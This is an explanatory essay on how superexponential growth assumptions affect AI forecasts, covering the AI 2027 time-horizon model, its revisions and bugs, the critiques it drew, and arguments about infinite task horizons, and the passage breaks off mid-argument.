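# Superexponential growth assumptions in AI forecasts: their effect on arrival dates and takeoff speed

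## What superexponential growth means and where it enters an AI forecast

Superexponential growth is growth in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Some forecasts of artificial intelligence assume that AI capability grows this way, which can move the predicted date of automated AI research by several years. Forecasters justify the assumption by arguing that skill at long tasks generalises, making still longer tasks easier to reach, or that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Several of the same forecasts also expect automated research to lead very quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually every mental task. That expectation comes partly from the superexponential assumption, but much of it rests on a separate premise about how much progress research produces once AI does all of it.

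The best-known forecast of this type is AI 2027, a scenario with supporting models published in April 2025. The AI Futures Project's companion essay, *Beyond The Last Horizon*, explains the forecast's starting point. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Model, which replaced the scenario's original models in December 2025. The original models and the new one both start from a single measurement, the time horizon.

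### From task length to a date

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs AI models on the same tasks. Models do well on short tasks and fail more often on longer ones, so METR can fit an S-shaped curve to a model's results and find the task length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. That length, measured in skilled-human working time, is the model's time horizon. The AI Futures Project gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in early 2025 and which had an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person fifteen minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a fifteen-minute horizon may itself take one minute or an hour to finish such a task.

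In 2025, METR estimated that the horizon doubles every seven months, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also considers a more recent doubling time of about four months. To estimate a milestone's arrival date, a forecaster needs today's horizon, the doubling time, and a guess at the horizon the milestone requires. METR used one month of human work, about 167 hours, as its threshold for AI with large economic effects. Starting from a horizon of one hour, reaching that threshold takes 7.4 doublings, or 52 months at seven months per doubling and 30 months at four.

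The AI Futures Model forecasts another milestone, the Automated Coder, which is an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. Nobody knows what time horizon this requires. In the December 2025 post, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, wonders whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be a hundred years.

Simple extrapolation plots progress against calendar time, but models improve because of greater computing power and better methods. Forecasters combine the two in a quantity called effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a company trains its next model with three times the computation, using new methods that need half as much computation for the same performance, effective compute grows sixfold. The AI Futures Model calculates how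 fast effective compute grows and, separately, how the time horizon responds to it. A superexponential assumption can go into either step, and its meaning depends on which one.

Takeoff is the period from automated coding or automated research to superintelligence, and its speed is measured by how long that period lasts. If two forecasts both place the Automated Coder in 2029, but one places superintelligence in 2030 and the other in 2040, the second takeoff is eleven times as long as the first.

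### The arithmetic of shrinking doublings

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it is a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis. Superexponential growth bends upward on the same graph. How sharply it bends depends on the doubling ratio, the time one doubling takes divided by the time the previous doubling took.

Let D be the length of the first doubling and q the doubling ratio. The doublings then take D, Dq, Dq² and so on. Call the sum of the first n of them T. Multiplying every term by q shifts the list along by one place, so T and qT have all their terms in common except the first term of T and the last term of qT. Subtracting gives T − qT = D − Dqⁿ, and so

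T = D(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q).

If q is exactly 1, every doubling takes D and the total is nD. If q is below 1, qⁿ shrinks towards zero as the doublings accumulate, and the total approaches a ceiling that it never passes:

S = D/(1 − q).

Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. That period ends at a finite-time singularity, a date at which the formula gives an infinite value.

To write the curve as a function of time, notice that after n doublings the share of S still to run is qⁿ. At time t, then, qⁿ = 1 − t/S. Solving for n, and using the fact that n doublings multiply the starting value H₀ by 2ⁿ, gives

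H(t) = H₀ × (1 − t/S)^(−a), where a = ln 2 / ln(1/q).

This is a power law in the time remaining before the singularity. Each time the remaining time halves, the quantity grows about 96-fold if q = 0.9 (exponent a of about 6.6) and doubles if q = 0.5 (a = 1).

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and first doubles after twelve months. If it grows exponentially, every later doubling also takes twelve months. If it grows superexponentially, the doublings get shorter. In this example each takes 10% less time than the last, the ratio AI 2027 used.

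| Time elapsed | q = 1 (exponential) | q = 0.9 (superexponential) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 2 |
| 2 years | 4 | 4.3 |
| 3 years | 8 | 10.4 |
| 5 years | 32 | 96 |
| 8 years | 256 | about 40,000 |
| 9 years | 512 | about 3.8 million |
| 10 years | 1,024 | infinite |

After two years the curves differ by less than a tenth, too little for a handful of noisy measurements to tell them apart. After five years they differ by a factor of three, and after eight years by a factor of about 150. By the time the data settle which curve is right, most of the period in which the answer is useful will have passed.

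The superexponential curve also changes which uncertainties matter. Suppose the first doubling takes one year and the first ten doublings are enough to reach a horizon of one month. Suppose also that a forecaster cannot decide whether the required horizon is one month or a hundred years, a gap of about ten more doublings. The stricter requirement adds ten years on the exponential curve but only 27 months at q = 0.9, because by then the doublings have become short. A forecaster who assumes q = 0.9 can therefore be almost agnostic about the required horizon and still produce a fairly narrow range of dates. However, small changes in q shift the dates substantially. The singularity comes after twenty years at q = 0.95, ten at 0.9 and five at 0.8.

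A constant ratio between successive doubling times is a modelling choice, and growth can be superexponential without one. If successive doublings took D, D/2, D/3, D/4 and so on, each would be shorter than the last, but their total time would grow without limit, so the curve would never reach a singularity. Twenty such doublings would still take only 43 months in the example above, against 105 months at q = 0.9. The singularity therefore matters less than it first appears to, because forecasters read the curve at a finite threshold, and the date they get depends on how quickly the doublings shorten before that point.

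### The population singularity of 13 November 2026

Demography has a precedent, with a singularity on a named day. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a professor of cybernetics, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a fit to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years in the journal Science. They argued, as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts, that people communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population solves its problems better and can grow at an ever higher rate. With the constants that *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) restates, their curve is

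population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

An exponent this close to 1 corresponds to a doubling ratio of almost exactly one half, so growth accelerates much faster than in the worked example, where the ratio is 0.9. The year 2026.87 is 13 November 2026. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out that this would also be von Foerster's 115th birthday, so he probably chose the exact day as a joke.

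Actual growth departed from the curve long before that date. Under the formula, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years remaining, so it should have passed 2% in 1977 and reached 14% in 2020. Instead it peaked at a little over 2% in 1963 and had dropped below 1% by 2020, according to Ortiz-Ospina's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026), which uses United Nations data. Sources disagree about when the forecast failed. Golosovsky's *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) dates the deviation from 1960, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* says it was evident from the late 1970s, and SciTechDaily says population fell behind only around 1993. Much of the disagreement may come from measuring different quantities, since the growth rate can fall for years before the total visibly drops below a forecast. The United Nations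 projection for 1 July 2026, reproduced in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), is 8.30 billion people, with growth of 0.83% over the year. The 1960 formula gives about 480 billion for the same day. It still gives about 31 billion if the singularity is moved five and a half years later, the full error that von Foerster and his students allowed.

The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung, finds the mathematics valid but sees a mistake in treating temporary demographic changes as timeless laws. A close fit to the data does little to rule out that mistake. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) fits the period from 1700 to 2000 with a curve that has a singularity in 2030, then gives a second curve that also follows the data but has a population peak instead of a singularity. Choosing between the two requires some knowledge of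 why birth rates change. AI forecasts also need an explanation of what drives growth, and they use three different mechanisms.

### Three sources of acceleration

A forecast that runs all the way to superintelligence passes through a chain of steps:

calendar time → effective compute → time horizon → Automated Coder → fully automated AI research → superintelligence

Inherent superexponentiality acts on the step from effective compute to time horizon. It is the claim that horizons would grow superexponentially even if AI gave no help with AI research, roughly because the skills that let someone complete a one-year project also let them complete a ten-year one. The AI Futures Model sets this with the doubling difficulty growth factor (the difficulty factor), which is the effective-compute growth that one horizon doubling needs, relative to the previous doubling. At 1, every horizon doubling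 needs the same number of doublings of effective compute, and at 0.9, each needs 10% fewer than the last. The factor directly affects the arrival date. After the Automated Coder appears, the horizon keeps growing in the model but no longer directly affects the results.

The research speed-up is how many times faster AI software research goes because of AI help. It enters one step earlier in the chain, between calendar time and effective compute, and acts on the software half of effective compute, because AI coding help does not build chip factories. It makes growth superexponential only if it keeps rising as the models improve. If AI help made effective compute grow twice as fast for ever, every doubling would take half as long, but the ratio between successive doubling times would stay at 1. The speed-up brings the Automated Coder closer and continues after it arrives, while AI writes all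 the code but people still choose the experiments, so it affects both the arrival date and the early part of takeoff.

These two mechanisms can look identical on a graph of horizon against date. The time one horizon doubling takes equals the growth in effective compute it requires, divided by the pace at which effective compute is growing. If the required growth falls by 10% with each doubling and the pace stays fixed, the doubling ratio is 0.9. If the required growth stays fixed and the pace rises by a ninth with each doubling, the ratio is also 0.9 and the curve is the same. If both happen at once, the ratio is 0.81, and the singularity in the worked example moves from ten years away to a little over five.

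Slower growth in the inputs can hide either mechanism. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists chip production, investment, recruitment and energy among the inputs that may stop growing at their present rates. If each doubling of the time horizon needs 10% less growth in effective compute than the last, but that growth also slows by 10% per doubling, the horizon trend will be exactly exponential despite the inherent superexponentiality. The shape of the trend alone therefore can't prove or refute the claim that longer tasks are becoming easier to reach. Telling the cases apart requires a separate measurement of effective compute or the research speed-up.

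Returns to research apply to the last stretch of the chain, after AI has taken over all AI research. Here software quality doubles, rather than the time horizon. The AI researchers improve the software they run on, which makes them better researchers, and each round of improvement may be faster or slower than the last. The returns, written r, are the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of chips, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last unless more computing power arrives. The geometric series applies too, with its own D and q.

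In the AI Futures Model, progress on this stretch depends largely on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Progress slows as good ideas get harder to find, but speeds up as AI gets better at picking which ones to test. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, the improvement in taste outweighs the growing difficulty, and AI that has fully automated research reaches superintelligence within months. In other runs, the acceleration dies down and AI reaches superintelligence only once more chips are available.

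The time horizon series does not determine r, because how performance on long tasks responds to effective compute is a separate question from how far software improves as research effort accumulates. A forecaster who combined a horizon doubling ratio of 0.9 with an r of 0.7 would expect an early Automated Coder, followed by a takeoff that depends on new hardware. One who combined exponential horizons with an r of 1.5 would expect a later arrival and, once research is automated, a takeoff that keeps speeding up.

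The horizon assumption affects takeoff indirectly, because it helps determine when takeoff begins and how much computing power is available then. In the AI Futures Model's simulations, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff. Kokotajlo is not sure this is right. Part of him thinks a late takeoff should be extremely fast, because so much computing power will have accumulated by then.

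## AI 2027's arrival model: each doubling 10% shorter

In AI 2027, the leading AI company has a superhuman coder by March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the modelling behind that date. It defines a superhuman coder as an AI that does every coding task in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for each human research engineer on 5% of its computing power. The AI writes and runs the experiments, but people may still decide which ones are worth doing.

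Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Nikola Jurkovic, then at Harvard University, built two simulations and ran them with separate sets of estimates. The time-horizon-extension model extrapolates METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts from the date at which AI matches the best human scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, then adds the estimated time AI needs to master large codebases, vague instructions and other difficulties of real work. Lifland puts more weight on benchmarks-and-gaps because it models those difficulties explicitly. But inherent superexponentiality matters much more in the time-horizon-extension model, which critics have concentrated on.

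### From fifteen minutes to ten years

The time-horizon model starts in spring 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of fifteen minutes. The first doubling takes a median of 4.5 months, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2.5 and 9. The median is a compromise between METR's long-run doubling time of seven months and two shorter figures, which are 3.5 months from 2024 onward, based on few data points, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

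The forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was ten years of work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He first guessed that an AI able to do real jobs that take the best engineers six months could automate large coding projects. He then raised the figure because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were often new to the code. On issues in METR's own software, newcomers took 5 to 18 times longer than the regular maintainers. Jurkovic's median was only a month and a half. He pointed out that the people METR timed would score a horizon of about 90 minutes, so AI might overtake them at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached ten years.

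Lifland put the probability of exponential growth at 45%, superexponential growth at 45% and subexponential growth at 10%. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. These probabilities cover only inherent superexponentiality, because the model adds the effect of AI helping with research afterwards. In a superexponential run, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and in a subexponential run it takes 10% more. Lifland and Jurkovic supported the superexponential case with METR's faster recent trend and the intuition that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

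With Lifland's ten-year requirement, the arithmetic is short. A work-year in the model is 2,000 hours, so ten of them make 20,000 hours, which is 80,000 times fifteen minutes. The base-2 logarithm of 80,000 is about 16.3, the number of doublings required. Exponential growth takes

16.3 × 4.5 = 73 months.

If each doubling is 10% shorter, the geometric series gives

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) / 0.1 = 37 months.

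Counting from April 2025, the exponential run reaches the required horizon in May 2031 and the superexponential run in May 2028. A subexponential run takes about 168 months, until 2039. Reaching Jurkovic's required horizon takes only ten doublings, or 45 months if growth is exponential and 29 if it is superexponential. The two required horizons differ by a factor of roughly eighty, which changes the arrival date by more than two years under exponential growth and by eight months under superexponential growth.

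The headline median is taken over runs of all three shapes, but it depends heavily on the superexponential runs because they make up close to half of the total. Suppose, as a simplification, that every superexponential run finished before every other run. Those runs would make up the first 45% of Lifland's results, and the median would fall among the fastest ninth of his exponential runs. More uncertainty about the doubling time, with the same best guess, would then make the median earlier, because a wider spread makes the fastest exponential runs faster.

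### Adding AI's help with research

An AI that reaches the horizon must also become fast and cheap, so the model adds a median of four months. It then shortens the whole path to account for the research speed-up. Finally, it subtracts 1.2 months because companies have better systems internally than the ones METR tests.

In Lifland's median estimates, AI makes software research about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder exists. The forecasters meant the part above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, so the speed-up halfway along should be 1 + 0.1 × √75, or 1.87. In the model, half of AI progress comes from software and half from computing power, so a research speed-up of 1.87 speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 1.43.

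The table below applies this intended formula to Lifland's median estimates. It includes the four months for cost and speed but leaves out the 1.2-month lead of internal models and a slowdown the simulation introduces around 2029, when investment and hiring become harder to expand.

| Growth before AI help | Months to superhuman coder, no research speed-up | Months with research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
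| Exponential | 77 | 50 |
| Superexponential (each doubling 10% shorter) | 41 | 27 |

On these medians, inherent superexponentiality alone brings arrival forward by 36 months, and the research speed-up alone by 27. Together they bring it forward by about 50 months, less than the sum of 63, because the research speed-up shortens any path by the same fraction and so removes fewer months from a superexponential path, which is already shorter.

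The table's "exponential" label is therefore misleading once AI starts helping with research. In that row, a doubling takes about 4.3 months at the start and about one month near the end. Almost all of the forecast assumed some acceleration, but a reader of the original write-up could easily have taken the 45% or 50% on "exponential" as the probability that METR's straight-line trend would continue. A computational physicist who writes as titotal raised this problem in a June 2025 critique. Lifland agreed that the label was unclear, and the write-up now specifies that the probabilities apply before AI research automation.

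### Why the starting horizon almost stops mattering

An AI with a horizon of fifteen milliseconds would be useless as a programmer. Its horizon is 60,000 times shorter than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so it needs nearly sixteen more doublings to reach the same goal. The next table shows the model's results from that starting point, with everything else unchanged: the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the requirement is ten work-years, and there is no research speed-up.

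| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months if exponential | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 | 36.9 |
| 15 milliseconds | 32.2 | 145 | 43.5 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 | 44.8 |

Lowering the starting horizon to fifteen milliseconds roughly doubles the exponential forecast but adds less than seven months to the superexponential one. On these estimates, the superexponential doubling times form a geometric series whose sum cannot exceed 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The first sixteen doublings take 37 of those months, so all later doublings, however many the goal requires, must fit in the remaining eight. A lower starting horizon only adds doublings at the end of the series, where each takes very little time.

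In a forum exchange soon after AI 2027 came out, Peter Johnson, a reader who ran the published code, reported that changing the starting horizon by factors of thousands and millions hardly moved the superexponential runs. With a starting horizon of fifteen nanoseconds, the full model's median slipped to 2035, but the most likely date stayed in mid-2026. Another commenter noticed that the model still gave such an AI about a 10% chance of becoming a superhuman coder within a year. Johnson objected that readers took the forecast for a measurement of how far AI had to go, when the result depended largely on an assumed singularity 25 to 90 months away (the range that follows from doubling times of 2.5 to 9 months). He thought the write-up should have put that assumption first, but it appeared only in a table of inputs.

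Lifland at first defended the results. He argued that they were not insensitive, since the median moved from 2027 to 2035, and that the most likely year stayed early partly because the model slows progress after 2029. After Johnson ran more tests, Lifland conceded that the model's behaviour at very low horizons was probably wrong. He explained that his 45% probability of superexponential growth already took the current horizon into account, and that he would have given a much lower probability if AI had been that weak. He also agreed that the write-up should have drawn more attention to the assumption.

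The AI Futures Project explained the flaw in the test in a fuller reply later in 2025. If doublings get shorter as horizons rise, they must have been longer when horizons were lower. Someone who starts the model at fifteen milliseconds should therefore use a longer first doubling, so that the doubling time has fallen to 4.5 months when the horizon reaches fifteen minutes. Working back sixteen doublings at a ratio of 0.9 gives a first doubling of about 24 months, and reaching a horizon of ten work-years then takes about 19 years instead of three and a half.

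This reply is correct about the experiment. The starting horizon and the first doubling time describe the same curve, so changing only one produces a different curve rather than an earlier point on the same one. But the reply doesn't refute Johnson's broader point. Given a first doubling of 4.5 months, the date depends mostly on the doubling ratio, which the forecasters chose by judgement and fixed at 0.9 in every superexponential run. Starting from fifteen minutes, a ratio of 0.95 gives 51 months and a ratio of 0.85 gives 28. Raising the ratio from 0.9 to 0.95 delays the date twice as much as making the starting horizon 60,000 times shorter.

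### The May 2025 revision

Lifland revised both models in May 2025 and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change. His median in the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The 80% interval had run from October 2025 to 2039, and now ran from April 2026 to 2052. The most likely year moved from 2026 to 2027. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, the median moved from December 2028 to March 2030.

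He also measured how much each change shifted the time-horizon median. Each figure comes from 5,000 simulations and could be off by a month or two, so the column does not add up exactly to the 18-month total.

| Change in May 2025 | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns in software research | 13 months later |
| Chance of superexponential growth rises with the horizon | 5 months later |
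| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later |
| Uncertainty about how much each doubling shortens | 1 month later |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |
| New schedule for growth of the research workforce | none |
| New schedule for growth of computing power | none |

The largest change corrected how the model calculates the research speed-up, and it alone delayed the median by more than a year. The revised model combines labour and computing power into research effort and assumes that each doubling of total effort to date yields the same amount of progress. If a field has absorbed ten years of effort, the next doubling takes another ten years' worth, and the one after that takes twenty. AI that multiplies the labour supply still speeds up research, but its work also adds to the total, so each further doubling takes more effort.

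The five-month change replaced the single draw at the start of each run. In the revised time-horizon model, a quarter of the runs are superexponential from the beginning and a tenth are subexponential. Most of the others start exponential and become superexponential after passing some longer horizon. According to titotal's reading of the code, about 15% of runs switch at a horizon of roughly one working day, and around 90% are eventually superexponential. Switching later delays arrival. A run that stays exponential up to an eight-hour horizon and then starts shortening its doublings takes about 54 months to reach ten work-years, midway between the 37 and 73 months of the original shapes.

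Titotal found the delayed switch hard to justify. The recent acceleration in METR's data could no longer support it, because in most of the revised runs growth was still exponential at the horizons METR had measured. Lifland replied that he had always been more confident about long tasks. He thought going from 100 years to 1,000 was likely far easier than going from one day to ten, but he was much less sure that going from one week to ten weeks was. He did not claim that an abrupt switch was the right way to express this. The schedule also addresses Johnson's objection only if the user extends it below the current horizon, where it begins by default. In his notes on the revision, Lifland advises anyone who lowers the starting horizon to lower the early chances of superexponential growth as well.

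Lifland tested the revised models by running them without inherent superexponentiality, without the research speed-up, and without either, and comparing each result with the full forecast. He also compared runs that are superexponential from the outset with runs that never are. Inherent superexponentiality mattered much more in the time-horizon model than in benchmarks-and-gaps, while the research speed-up was important in both. In his reply to titotal, Lifland wrote that the full revised models gave a roughly 25% to 40% probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Someone very confident that there was no inherent superexponentiality would get a significantly lower figure, though still above 10%. For the original benchmarks-and-gaps model with Lifland's estimates, titotal found that removing the research speed-up moved the median four years later.

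These models therefore allow an early arrival even without the 10% rule, if AI speeds up research as much as Lifland expects. The rule is much of the reason that arrival in 2027 is likely in them rather than just possible.

### Objections to the curve

Titotal's main objection was that the forecasters had picked an odd curve from the many superexponential ones without defending the choice. On the median estimates, their formula reaches infinity after 45 months. Beyond that point it raises a negative number to a fractional power, so it gives a complex number for the horizon in 2030. Titotal accepted that a formula can be useful over a short range even if it breaks down later, but argued that a curve with such unusual behaviour needs strong evidence. The write-up gave no reason for choosing 10% over any other figure.

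Lifland conceded that the function was fairly arbitrary and that the model would ideally have spread its weight over several functions. He had used a simple one because he had not spent long comparing them. Later he used his own coding experience to estimate the relative difficulty of doublings at different horizons, without first checking what his answers implied for the formula. His estimates suggested that the formula accelerates too much at short horizons relative to long ones. He tried other functions but found none that was comparably simple and fitted better, so he kept this one.

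In a follow-up comment, titotal pointed out that near the end of the curve, on the median estimates, AI goes from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks. A company would release a model that completes 80% of the shorter tasks and perhaps 40% of the longer ones, and five weeks later have one that completes 80% of the longer ones. Computing power, data and staff barely change in five weeks, and the research speed-up cannot explain the jump either, because the forecasting model counts it separately. This is a strong objection to reading the curve literally at extreme horizons, but a weaker one to the forecast itself. Jurkovic requires AI to handle tasks of a month and a half, which comes after ten doublings, when a doubling still takes about a month and a half. Lifland requires ten-year tasks, which come after sixteen doublings, when a doubling takes less than a month, so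 his estimate depends more on the part of the curve that titotal found incredible.

Johnson had a different worry, that the forecasters were counting the same evidence twice. They cited the faster growth in METR's horizons since 2024 as evidence for inherent superexponentiality, but their model also assumed that AI was already speeding up research, which could explain the same acceleration. Lifland answered that the two mechanisms are distinct and that a forecast should include both. That is a good reason to model both, but it does not show that the data support both. He later said that he relied more on conceptual arguments than on the recent acceleration.

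Titotal corrected one of the write-up's supporting arguments, and Lifland accepted the correction. The write-up had suggested that the trend would look more superexponential if it allowed for shrinking delays between training and release. GPT-4 was rumoured to have come out seven months after its initial training ended, whereas xAI released Grok 3 after about one month. Titotal showed that allowing for these delays has the opposite effect. If older models sat unreleased for longer, they existed earlier than the graph indicates, so more time separates old and new models and progress has been slower than it looks.

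### The fit to past data and the interpolation bug

Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's original series, which had only eleven data points. One curve used the forecasters' superexponential formula, and its best fit had a first doubling time of 4.6 months, with each later doubling 8.4% shorter than the one before. The other, which titotal named "quadexp", also accelerates but never reaches infinity. The two fit the past data almost equally well, but by 2030 the superexponential curve gives an infinite time horizon, while quadexp gives one of a few months. Quadexp meets Jurkovic's requirement in mid-2029 and Lifland's in mid-2031, compared with 2031 and 2035 for METR's plain exponential trend.

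The first curve's close fit shows that a doubling ratio near 0.9 was compatible with the data of early 2025, but the second curve also fits closely, so the fit is weak evidence for that ratio. Titotal concluded that a model with nine or more parameters was far too complex for so few observations. The AI Futures Project agreed that many futures fit the data, but it defended the extra parameters, arguing that forecasters would otherwise adjust for the same factors by intuition and nobody could inspect their adjustments.

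The forecast also included the research speed-up, which titotal's fitted curve left out. To test the full model, titotal ran it backwards from 2025. The superexponential version matched the historical horizons badly, and the exponential version did somewhat better. The research speed-up also took impossible values, falling to about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI assistance was slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had made research on AI methods 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

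The cause was a bug in the code, which interpolated the whole speed-up multiplier when Lifland had intended to interpolate only the part above 1. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code used a multiplier of 3.06 (1.1 × √(8.5/1.1)) instead of 1.87. Going backwards in time, the multiplier shrinks towards zero when it should level off at 1. With the medians used earlier, the bug shortens the exponential path from 50 months to 40 and the superexponential path from 27 to 21. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate its effect on the median in the full simulation at about nine months.

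Correcting the bug made the superexponential version follow the historical horizons much better and the exponential version fit the earliest points worse. The AI Futures Project admitted that the improvement was partly luck, because nobody had run the model backwards before publication. It also gave little weight to the oldest points, which come from a different set of very short tasks. The corrected fit removes titotal's evidence against the superexponential version, but it is only weak evidence for that version because it rests on eleven noisy points.

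Most readers saw only the simpler curve graphed on the AI 2027 website, which Lifland had meant to draw with each doubling 15% shorter and no separate research speed-up. Titotal established that this curve did not come from the model and that the graph omitted METR's two oldest data points. The AI Futures Project later found that a coding error had applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm instead of doublings of the horizon itself. Members of the team had meanwhile cited new OpenAI models that landed near the curve as support for the forecast. They apologised for the graph, but noted that the real model's central path was lower in 2025, so the new models would have landed above it. They also acknowledged that those results were better evidence of how fast horizons were doubling than of whether the doublings were getting shorter.

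After the May changes and the bug fix, Lifland's median in the time-horizon model was November 2029, 27 months later than in the April original, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 had fallen from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Model gives dates three to five years later than the April forecast. Lifland nevertheless came to think that 45% had been too low a weight for superexponential growth. He argued mainly that AI far more capable than people should eventually have an infinite or extremely long horizon, and that the skills long tasks require carry over from one long task to another. Neither reason depends on the shape of METR's trend.

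## The argument that longer tasks become easier to reach

Lifland's two reasons, the infinite horizon and the skills that carry over, are the usual arguments for inherent superexponentiality. Neither involves AI helping with AI research.

### An AI with no longest task

The infinite-horizon argument runs as follows:

1. At some finite date there will be an AI that does tasks of every length at least as well as skilled people.
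2. Such an AI has an infinite time horizon.
3. An exponential curve that starts at a finite value is still finite at every later date.
4. So at some point the time horizon must grow faster than exponentially.

Kokotajlo illustrates the argument with an AI that almost never fails at tasks that take professionals ten years. If its horizon doubles every six months, it needs four more doublings, or two more years, before it can do 160-year tasks. He finds it hard to believe that an AI so capable at ten-year tasks would need that long to reach 160-year ones.

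The third premise is arithmetic, but the second depends on what "horizon" means. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, but the AI doesn't have to beat those people. METR fits an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% success to zero as tasks get longer, so any AI, including a superintelligence, has a finite horizon by this measure.

Lifland and Jurkovic concede in a footnote to their forecast that, because METR grades AI on absolute success, it is unclear whether horizons would ever become infinite. They add that extremely long horizons would still lend the argument some support, but they don't know how much it matters over the range they forecast. People also succeed less often on longer tasks in METR's tests. The AI Futures Project attributes this to people being unwilling to spend months on artificial tasks for limited pay.

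A finite horizon reflects more ability than it seems to, because METR bases task lengths on the times of people who succeeded. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, after many excellent mathematicians had failed. METR's method would count this as a seven-year task, although hardly any mathematician could have done it even in seventy years. An AI that completed half of all such ten-year tasks would have a ten-year horizon, but it might already be better than the best people.

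Kokotajlo replies that the argument uses a more natural, relative reading of "horizon", on which an AI's horizon is the longest task it does as well as professionals given the same amount of time. An AI that beats people at everything then has an infinite horizon by definition. On METR's reading, some finite horizon of unknown length already matches the best people, and Kokotajlo grants that the measured trend could then grow smoothly forever. After debating the point, he put less weight on this argument and more on the intuition that long tasks resemble one another.

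He also has a toy model, which a commenter restated on the AI Futures Project's blog. It plots performance on a task against time spent, with a straight line each for people and the AI. The AI's line starts higher because the AI can do more immediately, but the human line is steeper because people make better use of extra time. The AI's horizon is the time at which the lines cross. Suppose the AI starts 10 points ahead and people gain 10 points an hour. If the AI gains nothing from extra time, the lines cross after one hour. If it gains 5 points an hour, they cross after two hours. A gain of 7.5 points an hour moves the crossing to four hours, and 8.75 moves it to eight. At 10 points an hour, the lines are parallel and never cross. Each doubling of the horizon takes half as much improvement as the last, so an AI whose hourly gain rises steadily reaches an infinite horizon on a definite date.

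This shows how a relative horizon can explode while the AI improves at an unremarkable pace. It doesn't make the argument work under METR's definition, though, and the explosion depends on the AI's line becoming as steep as the human one. If each generation of AI only halved the remaining gap, going from 5 to 7.5 to 8.75 points an hour, the horizon would keep doubling once per generation. The commenter, a physicist, also doubted the straight lines, since AI usually gains less and less from extra computing time until the gains stop. Kokotajlo agreed that the real curves flatten, for people as well as AI, but said that versions of the model with curved lines give the same qualitative result.

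Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argues against an infinite horizon in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, a thread of short posts. Lifland had told a commenter there that, if METR's test suite had no bugs or ambiguous tasks, his best guess was that AI at this level would have an infinite horizon. Hilton answered that this requires perfect reliability, which complex systems almost never have in practice. Suppose a system completes 99% of tasks that are 1 million years long. A 10-million-year task is at least as hard as ten of these in a row, which the system completes only 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Its success rate falls to one half after 69 in a row, so its horizon is at most 69 million years. Lifland called this the main argument that made him less inclined toward a finite-time singularity. He still found it odd that an AI at the limits of intelligence would almost always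 fail at some task length.

Ordinary exponential growth also reaches a horizon of 69 million years. Starting from one hour, that takes 37 doublings, or less than 22 years at seven months per doubling. If a superintelligence needs only a finite horizon, its eventual arrival is not evidence that growth is superexponential.

Even on Kokotajlo's reading, the first premise already assumes most of the conclusion. Someone who expects exponential growth can accept the other two premises and conclude that the present course will never lead to an AI better than people at everything. The argument also leaves the timing open. Horizons could double every seven months until 2040 and grow superexponentially after that, without changing any forecast that puts automated coding before 2040. The argument could even make a forecast later, because a forecaster who thought exponential growth was enough to match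 people at everything would learn that the trend can't reach that milestone. To move a date earlier, forecasters need a reason to expect the next few doublings to be easier.

### Skills that carry over to longer tasks

The general-skills argument offers such a reason:

1. An AI fails at tasks beyond its horizon because it lacks skills that those tasks require and shorter ones don't.
2. Each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the doubling before.
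3. AI gains skills at a steady rate as effective compute doubles.
4. So each doubling of the horizon needs less growth in effective compute than the last.

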